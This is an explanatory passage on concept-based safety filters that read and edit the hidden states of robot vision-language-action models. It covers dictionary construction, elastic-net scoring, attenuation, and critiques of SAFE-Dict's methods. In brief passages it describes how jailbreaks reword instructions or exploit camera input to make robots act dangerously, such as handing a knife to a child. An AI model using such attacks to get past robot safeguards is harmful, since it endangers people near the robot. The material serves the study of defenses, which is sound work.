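# Filtering unsafe behaviour inside vision-language-action robot models with learned concept dictionaries

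## What does a safety filter inside a robot model watch?

A vision-language-action model (VLA), which roboticists also call the policy, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. This training rewards the model for matching the demonstrated action when given the same images and instruction. The training objective has no term for danger, so a policy that can put a pot on a stove may well put a can of gasoline there too.

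A concept-based safety filter is a small addition to a trained VLA. While the robot runs, the filter rewrites the numbers the network computes internally as a mixture of concepts a person can name, such as "gasoline", "child" or "gripper closing". If the dangerous share of the mixture grows too large, the filter raises an alarm or weakens that share. Most of the evidence comes from two papers. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses dangerous tasks, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) addresses failing movements with a method called MIND.

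### One control step

A VLA works in a loop. The cameras deliver an image, the network computes a movement, the robot carries it out, and the next image shows the result. The loop is easiest to follow in OpenVLA, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Stanford, Berkeley and several partners. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a vision encoder that cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network, the projector, converts these lists into the format a language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, then processes the patches and the instruction together, layer by layer, and produces its output one token at a time, as a chatbot does.

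The tokens OpenVLA outputs stand for robot movements. The model divides the usual range of each action dimension into 256 bins and reassigns the 256 least used entries in its vocabulary to represent them, one per bin. Each action consists of seven tokens, which *SCALE* (2026) lists as shifts along three axes, rotations about three axes and the state of the gripper. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a single consumer graphics card.

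Wen and colleagues write the step for VLAs in general as

h = Φ(f_vis(I), f_lang(t)),  a = g_act(h).

Here I is the image, t is the instruction, and the two functions f encode them. The decoder Φ combines the encodings into the hidden state h, which is the list of numbers that one layer produces at one step, before the model computes the action. The action head g_act then turns h into the action a. In OpenVLA, h has 4,096 entries.

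A vision-language-action model has many hidden states, because every layer writes one vector for each position, which can be an image patch, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action. Anyone building a filter has to choose which of these vectors to read. Wen and colleagues use the last layer before the action head, while Ahmed and colleagues prefer a layer near the middle of the network, where they consider the scene well represented.

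A second family of models has a separate part for generating movement. *π0* (2024) added a 300-million-parameter "action expert" to a vision-language model of three billion parameters. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in small steps into a chunk of future actions, instead of using bins. This technique is called flow matching. During training, the designers blend a recorded movement with noise in proportions τ and 1 − τ, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the movement. At run time it follows that direction step by step, and each extra step takes more time, as *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

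The successor model, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), first writes a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then takes ten of these steps. The robot receives the result as target positions, 50 a second, and simple controllers follow them without trajectory planning or collision detection.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that π0.5 produces fifty actions per pass. At 50 actions a second, a robot that executed all of them would move for a full second before the model ran again and the filter had anything new to examine. This interval varies between set-ups. The simulated version of π0.5 that Ahmed and colleagues ran returns ten actions per pass, while LingBot-VLA 2.0, another model they tested, computes fifty but has the robot execute only ten.

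In Black and colleagues' design, the movement depends on the images and the subtask, not on the user's original request. If the user asked the robot to heat a full jerry can, the pass that generates the movement may receive only "pick up the jerry can". A filter that reads from that pass could lack the part of the request that made it dangerous.

Models with an action expert are in commercial use as of late 2026. The American start-up Physical Intelligence, which makes the π family, introduced π0.7 in April. The model combines a four-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter action expert, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. In October the company began offering its latest models as a hosted service. Nakamura (中村, 2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, reports that Weave Robotics uses the company's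 models to fold laundry at a San Francisco laundry business, and that Ultra, which packs warehouse orders, is also a partner.

Access to some other models is more limited. Google DeepMind has a waitlist for developers who want to use its newest VLA, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*, and Alibaba is piloting Qwen-RobotManip with selected customers, according to Zawya's *Entering the physical AI era*. But LingBot-VLA 2.0, from a company within Ant Group, is open source.

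Research on these filters mostly uses OpenVLA and π0.5. These models are older, but anyone can download them, which gives researchers the access to the hidden state that a filter needs. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers run their adapted models through the company's gateway. These customers would presumably need the company to install the filter.

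### Reading a vector as a sum of few directions

People can't interpret a hidden state by reading its 4,096 numbers, and usually no single number stands for gasoline. A two-number example shows why. If the hidden state had only two numbers, it would be a point on a sheet of paper, with the first number giving its distance to the right of the centre and the second its distance upward. Three arrows of length one start at the centre. "Gasoline" ends at (0.8, 0.6), "bowl" at (0.8, −0.6) and "stove" at (0, 1). Each arrow is a concept direction, and together they form a concept dictionary.

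Suppose the network now produces the point (0.8, 0.6). Neither number identifies gasoline on its own, because 0.8 could also come from "bowl" and 0.6 could also come from a weak "stove". Together, the two numbers place the point on the gasoline arrow, exactly one arrow length from the origin. That distance, measured in arrow lengths, is the coefficient of gasoline, which here is 1.

Ahmed and colleagues give the standard explanation, which is superposition. A policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes many quantities and each quantity is spread over several coordinates. Their tests found no single coordinate of OpenVLA that they could label with a meaning, but some coordinates in the action experts of π0.5 and LingBot-VLA did follow particular movements.

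In the drawing, one length of "bowl" plus 1.2 lengths of "stove" also gives (0.8, −0.6 + 1.2) = (0.8, 0.6), so the same hidden state has two correct descriptions. The method prefers few and small coefficients, which is what "sparse" means. It therefore picks gasoline alone, with a total of 1, over the mixture, with a total of 2.2. This preference assumes that only a few concepts are present at any moment. If the camera really did show a bowl on a stove, the method would still report gasoline, and the filter would raise a false alarm.

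More dimensions reduce the problem. Three arrows on a sheet of paper cannot all be nearly at right angles to each other, but in 4,096 dimensions a great many can, so one mixture seldom looks like another. Wen and colleagues call this property mutual incoherence, and their proof that a dictionary recovers the true directions depends on it. They assume the network has this property without proving it.

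In general form the sum reads

h = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c_M u_M + ε,

with M concept directions u, their coefficients c, most of them zero or close to it, and a remainder ε that no direction accounts for. The size of M differs greatly between the two works. Wen and colleagues settle on 128 concepts, which they name beforehand and then locate in the network. MIND's dictionary for OpenVLA has 16,384 directions, found without names, of which some forty to fifty are active at a time. In both cases a hazard for which the dictionary has no direction of its own may end up in ε, or spread thinly over directions with other names.

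### Three ways for harm to arise

The most obvious danger is an instruction that openly asks for something harmful. Wen and colleagues use examples such as putting a jerry can full of gasoline on a lit stove or a metal mug in a microwave. The objects are often harmless on their own but dangerous together.

An attacker can also manipulate an instruction by rewording or extending an ordinary command, or by exploiting what the camera shows, so that the harmful purpose gets past any caution the model has. In chatbots, this is called a jailbreak. It usually produces offensive text there, but in a robot it can lead to physical danger, such as handing a knife to a child. Some attacks interfere later, when the processed instruction becomes an action, so checking the instruction alone would not catch them.

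In the remaining case, nobody means any harm and the task is harmless, but the robot executes it badly. For example, a robot that should place a bowl on a plate closes its gripper before reaching the bowl. A shifted camera or an unusual starting position can cause such failures, and small errors also add up over a long task. These failures are common. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, according to the robot maker Figure, its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, on tasks like folding towels and making beds. A failure count alone does not separate harmless failures, such as a badly folded towel, from dangerous ones, such as a pot of hot water that misses the stove.

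SAFE-Dict addresses open and manipulated instructions. It explicitly excludes unstable control, perception errors and unexpected physical contact, which are roughly the problems MIND covers. The term "safety filter" therefore refers to two tools that both read hidden states but look for different problems.

A safeguard can check the instruction before it reaches the model, check the movement the model produces, or work inside the model. Wen and colleagues argue that the first two options work poorly. They write that input filters can detect signs of a jailbreak but miss plainly worded dangerous commands, while safety reminders in the prompt can catch those commands but miss jailbreaks. They add that checks on the output come too late when the model controls a robot.

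A filter on the model's hidden state can check the command and the image together before the robot's next movement begins. Suppose the command is "put the can on the stove", and the word "gasoline" appears only on the can's label. A text filter would find nothing wrong with the command, and an image filter would have to flag every gasoline can, even one stored in a garage.

This argument shows only that the evidence could be complete in the hidden state. Experiments must determine whether the network represents the hazard there, and in a form that a short list of directions can detect. "Not yet begun" is true only of the next movement, since ten seconds into the task the robot may already be holding the can. "Too late" applies better to a reviewer of finished plans than to a speed limit on the arm, which works at the moment of movement, whatever caused it.

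### Counting the errors

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting scene to success or the step limit. Imagine 100 of them, 20 with a dangerous instruction and 80 with a harmless one. Without a filter the robot carries out 17 of the 20 dangerous tasks and completes 60 of the 80 harmless ones. With the filter on, the same 100 episodes might give these figures:

| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
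|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (dangerous behaviour carried out, of 20) | 17, or 85% | 3, or 15% |
| Misses (no alarm in a dangerous episode, of 20) | – | 4, or 20% |
| False alarms (alarm in a harmless episode, of 80) | – | 8, or 10% |
| Task success rate (harmless task completed, of 80) | 60, or 75% | 56, or 70% |

An attack can fail even when the filter misses it, or succeed despite an alarm. In two of the four missed episodes, the robot drops the can on its own and the attack fails. In one of the 16 episodes with an alarm, the filter weakens the dangerous concept too little and the robot carries out the unsafe action. The attack success rate therefore depends on both the filter and the robot's own failures. A robot that never moved would score zero, so the task success rate has to be reported too.

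The task success rate also misses some false alarms. In the example, the filter raises eight, but the robot still completes the task in four of those episodes. The success rate therefore drops by only four episodes, and readers can't work out the number of false alarms from it. The rate also depends on what counts as success. On one household benchmark, Wen and colleagues report both a success rate that ignores safety and a "safe success rate" that counts only tasks completed without breaking a safety condition.

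A monitor for failing movements is scored differently. Suppose the 80 harmless episodes, run without the danger filter, split into 60 successes and 20 failures. If the monitor raises an alarm in three of the successes, its false alarm rate is 5%, because Ahmed and colleagues divide by successful episodes only. If it raises no alarm in two of the failures, its miss rate is 10%. An alarm while the robot fumbles an ordinary bowl is therefore an error for a filter like SAFE-Dict but a correct detection for MIND.

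## How is a dictionary of dangerous and harmless concepts built?

Wen and colleagues build the SAFE-Dict dictionary before the robot starts work, without changing the robot model. A vision-language model lists the objects in the training scenes, and a language model writes sentences about each object and rates its danger. The researchers then run the sentences through the robot model and use its hidden states to compute one direction for each concept. If the direction named "gasoline" actually represents something else, it will cause misses and false alarms that adjusting the alarm threshold cannot fix.

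### From scenes to sentences

For each training image and its instruction, Qwen2.5-VL lists at most ten items that matter for the task or its safety, with the most important first. In one example from the prompt, an instruction to move a cup away from a lit stove gives "cup, lit stove". The model should keep an adjective only if it changes the task or the risk, so "metal mug" is correct when the mug is going into a microwave, but "red mug" is wrong if the robot only has to pick it up. The model also must not guess, for example by listing "gasoline" for an instruction about a "flammable item".

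This rule keeps invented objects out of the dictionary, but it also keeps gasoline out unless some scene or instruction contains it, and ordinary household demonstrations presumably seldom do. Wen and colleagues write that the scenes come from the robot model's training data. In a later experiment, however, they use a dictionary learned on Libero-Harm, their own set of dangerous household tasks, which also serves as a test. If the hazards in the dictionary came from the test tasks, the filter already had a direction for each danger in the test. A good score would then be weak evidence that the filter works on hazards missing from the dictionary.

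A real instruction such as "Put the apple into the basket" combines an apple, a basket and the act of putting, so nobody can tell from one hidden state which part of it represents the apple. To isolate each concept, Wen and colleagues use a language model, Qwen-3, to write new sentences in the style of robot instructions, all containing the same noun. For "bowl" it produced "Pick up the ceramic bowl from the kitchen counter", and for "gasoline" it produced "Carry the empty gasoline can to the refill station". The rooms, verbs and neighbouring objects vary, so the noun should be the only thing the sentences have in common.

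The default is 40 sentences per concept. The published prompt specifies exactly 300 sentences in its rules but 128 in its last line. Wen and colleagues do not explain why these numbers differ from the default.

The paper describes each sentence as containing exactly one target concept, but the prompt also requests realistic neighbouring objects. One published bowl sentence, "Position the bowl in front of the child's high chair", also mentions a child, and another mentions a stove. A few extra objects among 40 sentences do little damage if they differ from one another, but one that recurs is worse. Most of the published gasoline sentences mention a can or a container, so the "gasoline" direction could partly represent cans.

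### From sentences to directions

Wen and colleagues feed each sentence into the robot model together with an image and record the hidden state of the last layer, but they don't specify which position in that layer they read. They call the image "paired", but Qwen-3 generated the sentences, so none came with a photograph, and the paper doesn't explain how to choose one. If the image for a sentence about gasoline shows no gasoline, the resulting direction may capture the word but not what gasoline looks like. A filter using that direction could miss a can that only its label identifies as gasoline.

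For 128 concepts with 40 sentences each, the robot model has to process 5,120 inputs. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions a second, this takes roughly a quarter of an hour, far less time than retraining a robot model.

Each concept now has 40 hidden states. Wen and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these states vary most, called the first principal component, and take it as the concept direction. The 128 concept directions form the columns of a table, the dictionary D, which has 4,096 rows for OpenVLA.

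The dictionary's directions span at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, or about 3%. Wen and colleagues argue that a small dictionary is enough because physics limits what a robot can do, so only a few concepts lead to harm. In their tests, a larger dictionary brought little further gain.

### What the principal component picks up

PCA finds what differs most among the sentences. The noun, however, is what the sentences have in common. An invented network with only three numbers in its hidden state shows why this could be a problem. The first number holds everything that all robot instructions share, such as their grammar and the kitchen in the picture. The second is the amount of gasoline. The third depends on the verb, with −2 for "carry", 0 for "place" and 2 for "pour". Three sentences about gasoline then give

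(10, 1, −2), (10, 1, 0), (10, 1, 2).

The usual form of PCA first subtracts the mean. In the standard definition, which the review *Representation Learning* (2012) also gives, the principal components are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and covariance measures how far the points lie from their average. The average here is (10, 1, 0), and subtracting it leaves

(0, 0, −2), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2).

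The gasoline has disappeared because its amount was the same in all three sentences. The first principal component is (0, 0, 1), the verb direction. A dictionary built this way would give the label "gasoline" to a direction that separates carrying from pouring. Three bowl sentences with the same verbs would produce the same direction, labelled "bowl".

Without the subtraction, PCA looks for the direction along which the points lie farthest from zero. To find it, one multiplies each pair of coordinates and averages the products over the three sentences:

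| | Shared | Gasoline | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Gasoline | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Verb | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |

The leading eigenvector of this matrix is (10, 1, 0)/√101 ≈ (0.995, 0.100, 0). This direction no longer has a verb component, but it now consists almost entirely of the shared part.

Adding a fourth number for bowls gives the order shared, gasoline, bowl, verb. The dictionary's gasoline direction is then (10, 1, 0, 0)/√101, and its bowl direction is (10, 0, 1, 0)/√101. The large shared number makes these directions nearly the same. Their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

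When two directions are nearly parallel, small changes in the hidden state can cause large changes in the coefficients. A plain bowl scene at (10, 0, 1, 0) still decomposes correctly into about 10 units of "bowl" and no "gasoline". But if a disturbance moves the point to (10, 0.5, 0.5, 0), the same dictionary gives about 5 units of each. Shifting two coordinates by half a unit each raises the gasoline coefficient by about five, which could be enough to trigger a false alarm.

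The proportions in this example are made up, and PCA could work better on a real network. If the amount of gasoline varied strongly from sentence to sentence, and more than the verb did, PCA with the mean removed would find it. But Qwen-3 has to use the noun in every sentence, which tends to keep the amount steady.

Wen and colleagues do not state whether they subtract the mean before applying PCA. In the main text they write only that the component captures the "most consistent variation", which would fit either version. In the appendix they call their formula the "population covariance", but it contains no subtraction. An optional step at run time does subtract a mean μ from the hidden state and divide by a spread σ. They do not define which hidden states μ and σ come from, and their algorithm for building the dictionary has no such step.

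If μ were the average over the sentences of all 128 concepts, and the builders subtracted it before computing the directions, the shared 10 would disappear and the gasoline component would barely change. In the example, this would still not be enough, because the verb component has an average square of 2.67 and the gasoline component only about 1.

### The theorem and its conditions

Wen and colleagues offer a proof sketch that their procedure finds the right directions. They write the sparse sum from the first section compactly as h = Ac + ε, where the columns a of A are the true concept directions and ε is noise. For the sentences about concept i, they further assume

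E[h hᵀ] = λᵢ aᵢ aᵢᵀ + Σ_noise, with λᵢ > 0.

The left side is the matrix of average products from the example, taken over all possible sentences about the concept. On the right, the concept contributes a single pattern of strength λ, and the rest is noise. The identifiability theorem then has three conditions. Under "concept-selective sampling", the sentences activate the target concept and suppress the others. The noise is bounded. There is also a spectral gap, meaning that the strongest direction in the matrix stands clearly above the next one. With high probability, the angle between the computed direction â and the true direction a then satisfies

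sin ∠(âᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ O(√(log d / nᵢ)),

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state and n is the number of sentences. For d = 4,096 and n = 40 the square root is about 0.46, the sine of 27 degrees. The O hides an unknown constant, so 27 degrees is not a guarantee. The formula does give the rate of improvement: four times as many sentences halve the bound. Bounds of this kind normally assume independent samples, and 40 sentences from one language model answering one prompt are hardly independent.

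The theorem's conditions exclude the gasoline example, where the method would fail whether or not PCA removes the mean. If the mean is kept, the shared part has a strength of 100 and gasoline a strength of 1. Every sentence activates the shared part, so the sampling is not concept-selective. If the mean is removed, gasoline has a strength of 0, which violates λ > 0, and all the variation comes from the verb.

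Measuring the gap alone wouldn't rule out these cases. Both versions of the example have a large gap (101 against 2.67 with the mean kept, and 2.67 against 0 with it removed), but the gap separates the wrong direction from the others. Wen and colleagues don't show that Qwen-3's sentences meet the conditions, so the evidence has to come from the finished directions. In their later checks, most directions retrieved scenes with the right object, which suggests that the real dictionary avoids the worst of both cases.

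They also require the dictionary as a whole to be mutually incoherent, a condition that two directions with a cosine of 0.99 would violate. Even when all the conditions hold, PCA determines a direction only up to its sign. It may return the gasoline direction or its opposite, so the filter later has to ignore the sign of each coefficient.

A second theorem bounds the filter's error on new instructions and scenes. The bound is the sum of an ideal filter's error, a term for wrongly estimated coefficients, and a term that grows with √(M/n), where M is the number of concepts and n is now the total number of sentences. With 40 sentences per concept, M/n is 1/40 for a dictionary of any size, so adding concepts doesn't loosen this part of the bound. The theorem also assumes "concept sufficiency", which means that the amounts of the concepts alone determine whether a situation is dangerous.

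### Earlier dictionaries and the use of contrast

The method comes from work on language models, where researchers usually compare sentences that differ in the concept. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, chose texts that contain a concept to different degrees and had the model consider how much of it each text contains. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the next step, which is to run PCA on the differences between hidden states. Because the texts vary in the concept itself, the resulting component is more likely to track it.

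SAFE-Dict's closest predecessor is Parsimonious Concept Engineering, or *PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a method for making chatbots less toxic. It takes the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English, and uses GPT-4 to write about 30 short scenarios for each. It then subtracts a hidden state for a different word from each of a word's hidden states, scales the difference to length one and applies PCA. In the example, a gasoline sentence minus a bowl sentence gives (0, 1, −1, v), where v is the difference between their verbs. This removes the shared 10 but leaves the verbs, so PCA could still follow them if they outweigh the nouns. SAFE-Dict's published procedure does not include this subtraction.

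PaCE also shows why a safety dictionary needs harmless entries. Luo and colleagues give the example of removing "red" from a hidden state that represents "red apple". If "red" is the only direction available, the method also removes any part of "apple" that points the same way. The same problem occurs with the arrows from the first section, where gasoline ended at (0.8, 0.6) and bowl at (0.8, −0.6). Because the two arrows partly overlap, a dictionary with only gasoline would describe a plain bowl as 0.28 lengths of gasoline. Once "bowl" is in the dictionary, it accounts for the whole point and the gasoline coefficient falls to zero.

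Ordinary words in the dictionary can also keep a harmless sentence from being treated as dangerous. In a sentence about killing time, the hidden state should lie closer to "spend" and "time" than to the dangerous sense of "kill". If the dictionary contains those two words, the sparse mixture can use them instead of "kill".

Luo and colleagues tested how dictionary size affects the safety score of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on jailbreak prompts. The score was 50.2% when the dictionary held a handful of emotions and they removed "disgust", and 57.6% when it held 10,000 concepts and they removed "harmful". Because both the dictionary and the removed concept changed, the gain cannot be attributed to size alone. The full method, which removes the 50 concepts GPT-4 ranked as most undesirable, reached 76.5%.

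PaCE learned its directions from text, but a robot also needs to recognise things it sees. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh et al., 2024) used dictionary learning to explain models that process images. The resulting concepts correspond to both pictures and words.

*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses images as well as text to build a safety dictionary. Its method, DACO, takes concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and looks for matching examples in a large collection of captioned images. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits another text or an image, compares each concept's name with both the caption and the image. DACO then ranks the captioned images by the product of the two similarities, so an image ranks low if only its caption fits the concept.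 For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

DACO doesn't use PCA. For each concept it averages the hidden states of the best-matching pairs and subtracts the average for an equal number of badly matching pairs. If both groups in the example contain the same mix of verbs, the result is

(10, 1, 0, 0) − (10, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1, 0).

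The shared part and the verb both cancel. The sign is also no longer arbitrary, since the direction points from scenes without gasoline to scenes with it. The remaining −1 appears because the contrast consists only of bowls. With a varied set of other objects, it would be divided into smaller amounts among them. This would be a simple change to how SAFE-Dict is built, since the sentences for the other 127 concepts already exist.

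The three dictionaries differ most in scale and in their source material:

| | PaCE | DACO | SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model it works on | Chatbots | Chatbots that accept images | Robot models and planning agents |
| Concepts | 40,000 collected, 10,000 used | 15,661 | 128 |
| Examples | About 30 invented scenarios per concept | Over 400,000 captioned images in total | 40 invented instructions per concept, each with an image |
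| Direction | PCA on differences | Difference of averages | PCA, with no contrast described |
| Judgement of harm | GPT-4 sorts concepts for each task | A larger vision-language model rates concepts | Qwen-3 gives a number from 0 to 1 |

Luo and colleagues used the hand-built dictionary in DACO as the starting point for training a sparse autoencoder with 14,336 directions. They labelled these directions as desirable or undesirable by their closeness to the rated concepts. On a set of jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-VL, the model's safety score was 0.54 without a filter, 0.75 with the hand-built dictionary and 0.84 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder was also faster, adding about 15% to the time per word fragment, compared with 49% for the hand-built dictionary. Named concepts seem to be a useful starting point that training can improve. However, these results are for chatbots, and captioned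 web images rarely show a scene from a robot's point of view in the middle of a task.

### Where the harm weights come from

In SAFE-Dict, Qwen-3 adds a harm weight at the end of its list of sentences for each concept. The filter needs this weight because a direction for "gasoline" doesn't indicate that gasoline is dangerous. The prompt includes five reference values: 0.02 for a paper towel, 0.10 for a water glass, 0.30 for a fork, 0.65 for scissors and 0.85 for a bleach bottle. Qwen-3 has to consider whether the object can injure someone, contains or gives access to hazardous substances, lends itself to misuse, breaks or spills easily, or is legally or ethically sensitive.

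Each noun has the same weight in every scene, so a gasoline can on a garage shelf counts as much as one on a stove. Wen and colleagues also list "child" among the harmful concepts in one of their checks, although a child is the one in danger, not the hazard. The filter ignores every concept that isn't on a list of harmful ones. Even a paper towel has a weight of 0.02, so the list must depend on some cutoff, which Wen and colleagues don't give.

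The exact weights matter little for stopping dangerous tasks. Wen and colleagues changed only the weights and tested the filter on Libero-Harm, where the unprotected OpenVLA carried out about 85% of the dangerous tasks. The original weights reduced this to 7.8%. Rounding them to 0 or 1 gave 8.8%, shuffling them among the harmful concepts gave 13.1%, and setting the weight of every concept to 1, including bowls and towels, gave 8.4%. The weights mainly help the filter avoid interfering with ordinary tasks. When every weight was set to 1, the share of completed tasks on the household benchmark IS-Bench fell from 59.2% to 52.1%.

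One could also estimate the weights from what actually happened. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do this for language models that produce only text. Their method sorts the hidden state at each word fragment into one of 800 recurring patterns, which they call concepts. For each concept they count the training responses in which it appears, N, and how many of those carry the label "harmful", H. With r as the share of harmful responses overall, the estimate is

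p = (H + 10r) / (N + 10).

The tens pull p towards the overall share of harmful responses when a concept appears in few responses. Suppose 20% of all responses are harmful and a concept appears in five responses, four of them harmful. The raw share is 80%, but p is (4 + 2)/15, or 40%. With 400 harmful responses out of 500, p would be about 79%. Garg and colleagues rescale p to a score between −1 and 1, where 0 means the concept is as harmful as the average. The two cases score 0.25 and about 0.74.

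Such a score is based on evidence, unlike Qwen-3's rating of a bleach bottle. But collecting that evidence for a robot would be expensive, because somebody would have to record and label many episodes, including dangerous ones. The score also doesn't account for severity. Suppose 1% of all episodes end in harm, and knives appear in 200 episodes, two of which end in injury. Knives would then score 0, the same as an average object, even if the injuries were deep cuts and the other harms were broken cups. A language model's rating can account for severity, because the model rates what could happen as well as how often.

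Garg and colleagues describe their scores as associations, so a concept can score high just because it tends to accompany harmful text. Their concepts also start without names. They had Google's Gemini label the 796 concepts that appeared in at least 25 responses, and repeated runs produced consistent names for only 422. For the rest, an engineer would know how often the concept accompanies harm but not what it represents.

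## How does the filter decide and act while the robot is running?

SAFE-Dict scores one hidden state at a time and, if the score is too high, changes the state before the model turns it into a movement. The original and revised versions of Wen and colleagues' paper describe several of these steps differently, and the revised version gives the more complete procedure.

### Scoring a hidden state

The filter looks for the coefficients z, one for each of the 128 concepts in the dictionary D, that minimise

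‖h − Dz‖² + α‖z‖₁ + β‖z‖².

The expression ‖h − Dz‖² is the squared length of the remainder. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and penalising it pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. ‖z‖² is the sum of their squares. Statisticians call the combination of these two penalties on z the elastic net. Wen and colleagues set α to 0.01 and β to 0.0005.

The squares matter when two directions nearly coincide. Suppose the dictionary contained the same direction twice, once as "gasoline" and once as "can". A state one unit along that direction could be one unit of "gasoline", one unit of "can" or half of each. All three leave the same remainder and have the same sum, so without the squares a tiny disturbance could change which one the filter chooses. The squares make it always choose the even split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5, while 1² is 1. This makes the coefficients steadier,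 but it can also understate a hazard. With harm weights of 0.9 for gasoline and 0.2 for cans, the state would score 0.9 if gasoline received the whole coefficient, but only 0.55 after the split.

The trigger score is

s(h) = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the concepts on the harmful list and w is the harm weight. The filter fires when the score exceeds 0.85.

The calculation is easy to do by hand if all directions have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Each coefficient then depends only on its own projection p, which is how far the hidden state reaches along that direction. For projections above α/2, the minimum lies at

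z = (p − α/2) / (1 + β),

and projections smaller than α/2 in size give zero. The next table uses invented projections and weights for a scene with gasoline, a stove and a bowl.

| Concept | Projection | Coefficient | Harm weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.9 | 0.805 |
| Stove | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.3 | 0.148 |
| Bowl | 0.70 | 0.695 | 0 | 0 |

The score is about 0.95, so the filter fires. Gasoline alone would have scored just below the threshold, and the stove pushes the score above it, which is sensible. But because the score is only a sum, replacing the stove with a fork, which also has a weight of 0.3, would have triggered the filter too, even though gasoline next to a fork is no more dangerous than gasoline by itself.

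Many small contributions can also trigger the filter. If 30 harmful concepts each had a coefficient of 0.05 and a weight of 0.6, the score would be 0.90 and the filter would fire with no hazard clearly present. The right threshold therefore depends on how many harmful concepts the dictionary contains, and 0.85 may not suit a larger dictionary.

It also depends on the scale of the hidden state, because doubling every number in h roughly doubles the coefficients. The optional step that subtracts μ and divides by σ changes this scale. If σ has a separate value for each of the 4,096 entries in OpenVLA's hidden state, the adjusted state has a typical length of √4,096 = 64, and its projection onto an arbitrary direction is typically about 1 in size. A single concept with a weight of 0.9 could then set off the filter by chance, and with dozens of harmful concepts it would fire almost constantly.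 A usable filter would need a different scaling or a higher threshold. Anyone rebuilding the filter with this option would also have to add a step that converts the adjusted state back before it reaches the action head, which needs input at the original scale, because the published algorithm has no such step.

In the paper's tests, raising α from 0.0001 to 0.01 cut the attack success rate on BadRobot, a set of jailbreaks, from 60% to 6%. In the example, the same change would only move the score from 0.959 to 0.954. This difference probably means that, unlike in the example, the real concept directions overlap a good deal, the coefficients are much smaller than 0.9, or the software weights the penalty differently from the formula.

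### Subtracting the dangerous part

Once the score passes the threshold, the filter ranks the harmful concepts by their contributions w|z| and selects the top eight. It multiplies their coefficients by 1 − γ, where γ is the attenuation strength. Wen and colleagues use γ = 0.6, so 40% of each selected coefficient remains. All other coefficients stay as they are. With z* for the original coefficients and z′ for the new ones, the filter then rebuilds the hidden state as

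h̃ = Dz′ + (h − Dz*).

The bracket contains the remainder, which the filter puts back unchanged. Rearranging gives

h̃ = h + D(z′ − z*) = h − 0.6 Σ zᵢ*uᵢ,

where the sum covers only the selected concepts and u is a concept direction. The rebuilding therefore amounts to a subtraction. The filter takes the original hidden state and removes 60% of its most dangerous components.

In the example, attenuating gasoline alone lowers its coefficient from 0.895 to 0.358 and the score from 0.95 to about 0.47. Under the published setting, the stove would also be among the top eight, since the scene contains only two harmful concepts. Its coefficient would fall to 0.198 and the score to about 0.38. The model would continue with

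h̃ = h − 0.537 u_gasoline − 0.297 u_stove.

The filter doesn't change the bowl's coefficient or any part of h that the dictionary has no direction for. If it doesn't fire, z′ equals z* and h̃ is exactly h, so the filter has no effect on the robot, even if the dictionary fits h poorly.

The subtraction also works if principal component analysis returned a direction with the wrong sign, because the coefficient z changes sign too and the product zu stays the same. The score doesn't change either, since it uses |z|. But using |z| also means that a state pointing strongly *away* from a correctly oriented gasoline direction counts as dangerous.

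The subtraction method comes from PaCE, the earlier filter for chatbots. PaCE also puts the remainder back, because it may contain useful information that the dictionary doesn't cover, such as grammar. In a robot model, the remainder might include the position of the arm or the distance to the bowl. Unlike the robot filter, PaCE has no threshold and always sets the coefficients of undesirable concepts to zero, so it removes every trace of them, even from a harmless sentence.

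SAFE-Dict's response changes abruptly at its threshold of 0.85. A state with a score of 0.84 passes unchanged, but a score of 0.86 drops to about 0.34 if the top eight include every active harmful concept. The slightly riskier state then ends up with much less of the dangerous concepts. If the score hovers around the threshold, the correction may switch on and off from one movement to the next. A score above about 2.1 stays above 0.85 even after attenuation. The algorithm doesn't check the score again, so the model continues with a state that the filter would still classify as dangerous.

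### From the changed state to a movement

The filter passes the altered state to the rest of the model, whose existing weights determine what the robot does, so the filter itself never computes a safer movement.

OpenVLA writes its actions as tokens, and each possible token has its own list of weights v. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the output, the token's score is the product v·h. Subtracting the gasoline component therefore changes the score of every token by

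−0.6 z (v·u).

The change depends on how much each token's weights overlap with the gasoline direction. Suppose the can is in the gripper, the stove lies ahead, and the model chooses between three tokens for the forward axis. The numbers are again invented, and only gasoline is attenuated:

| Token | Score before | Overlap with gasoline | Score after |
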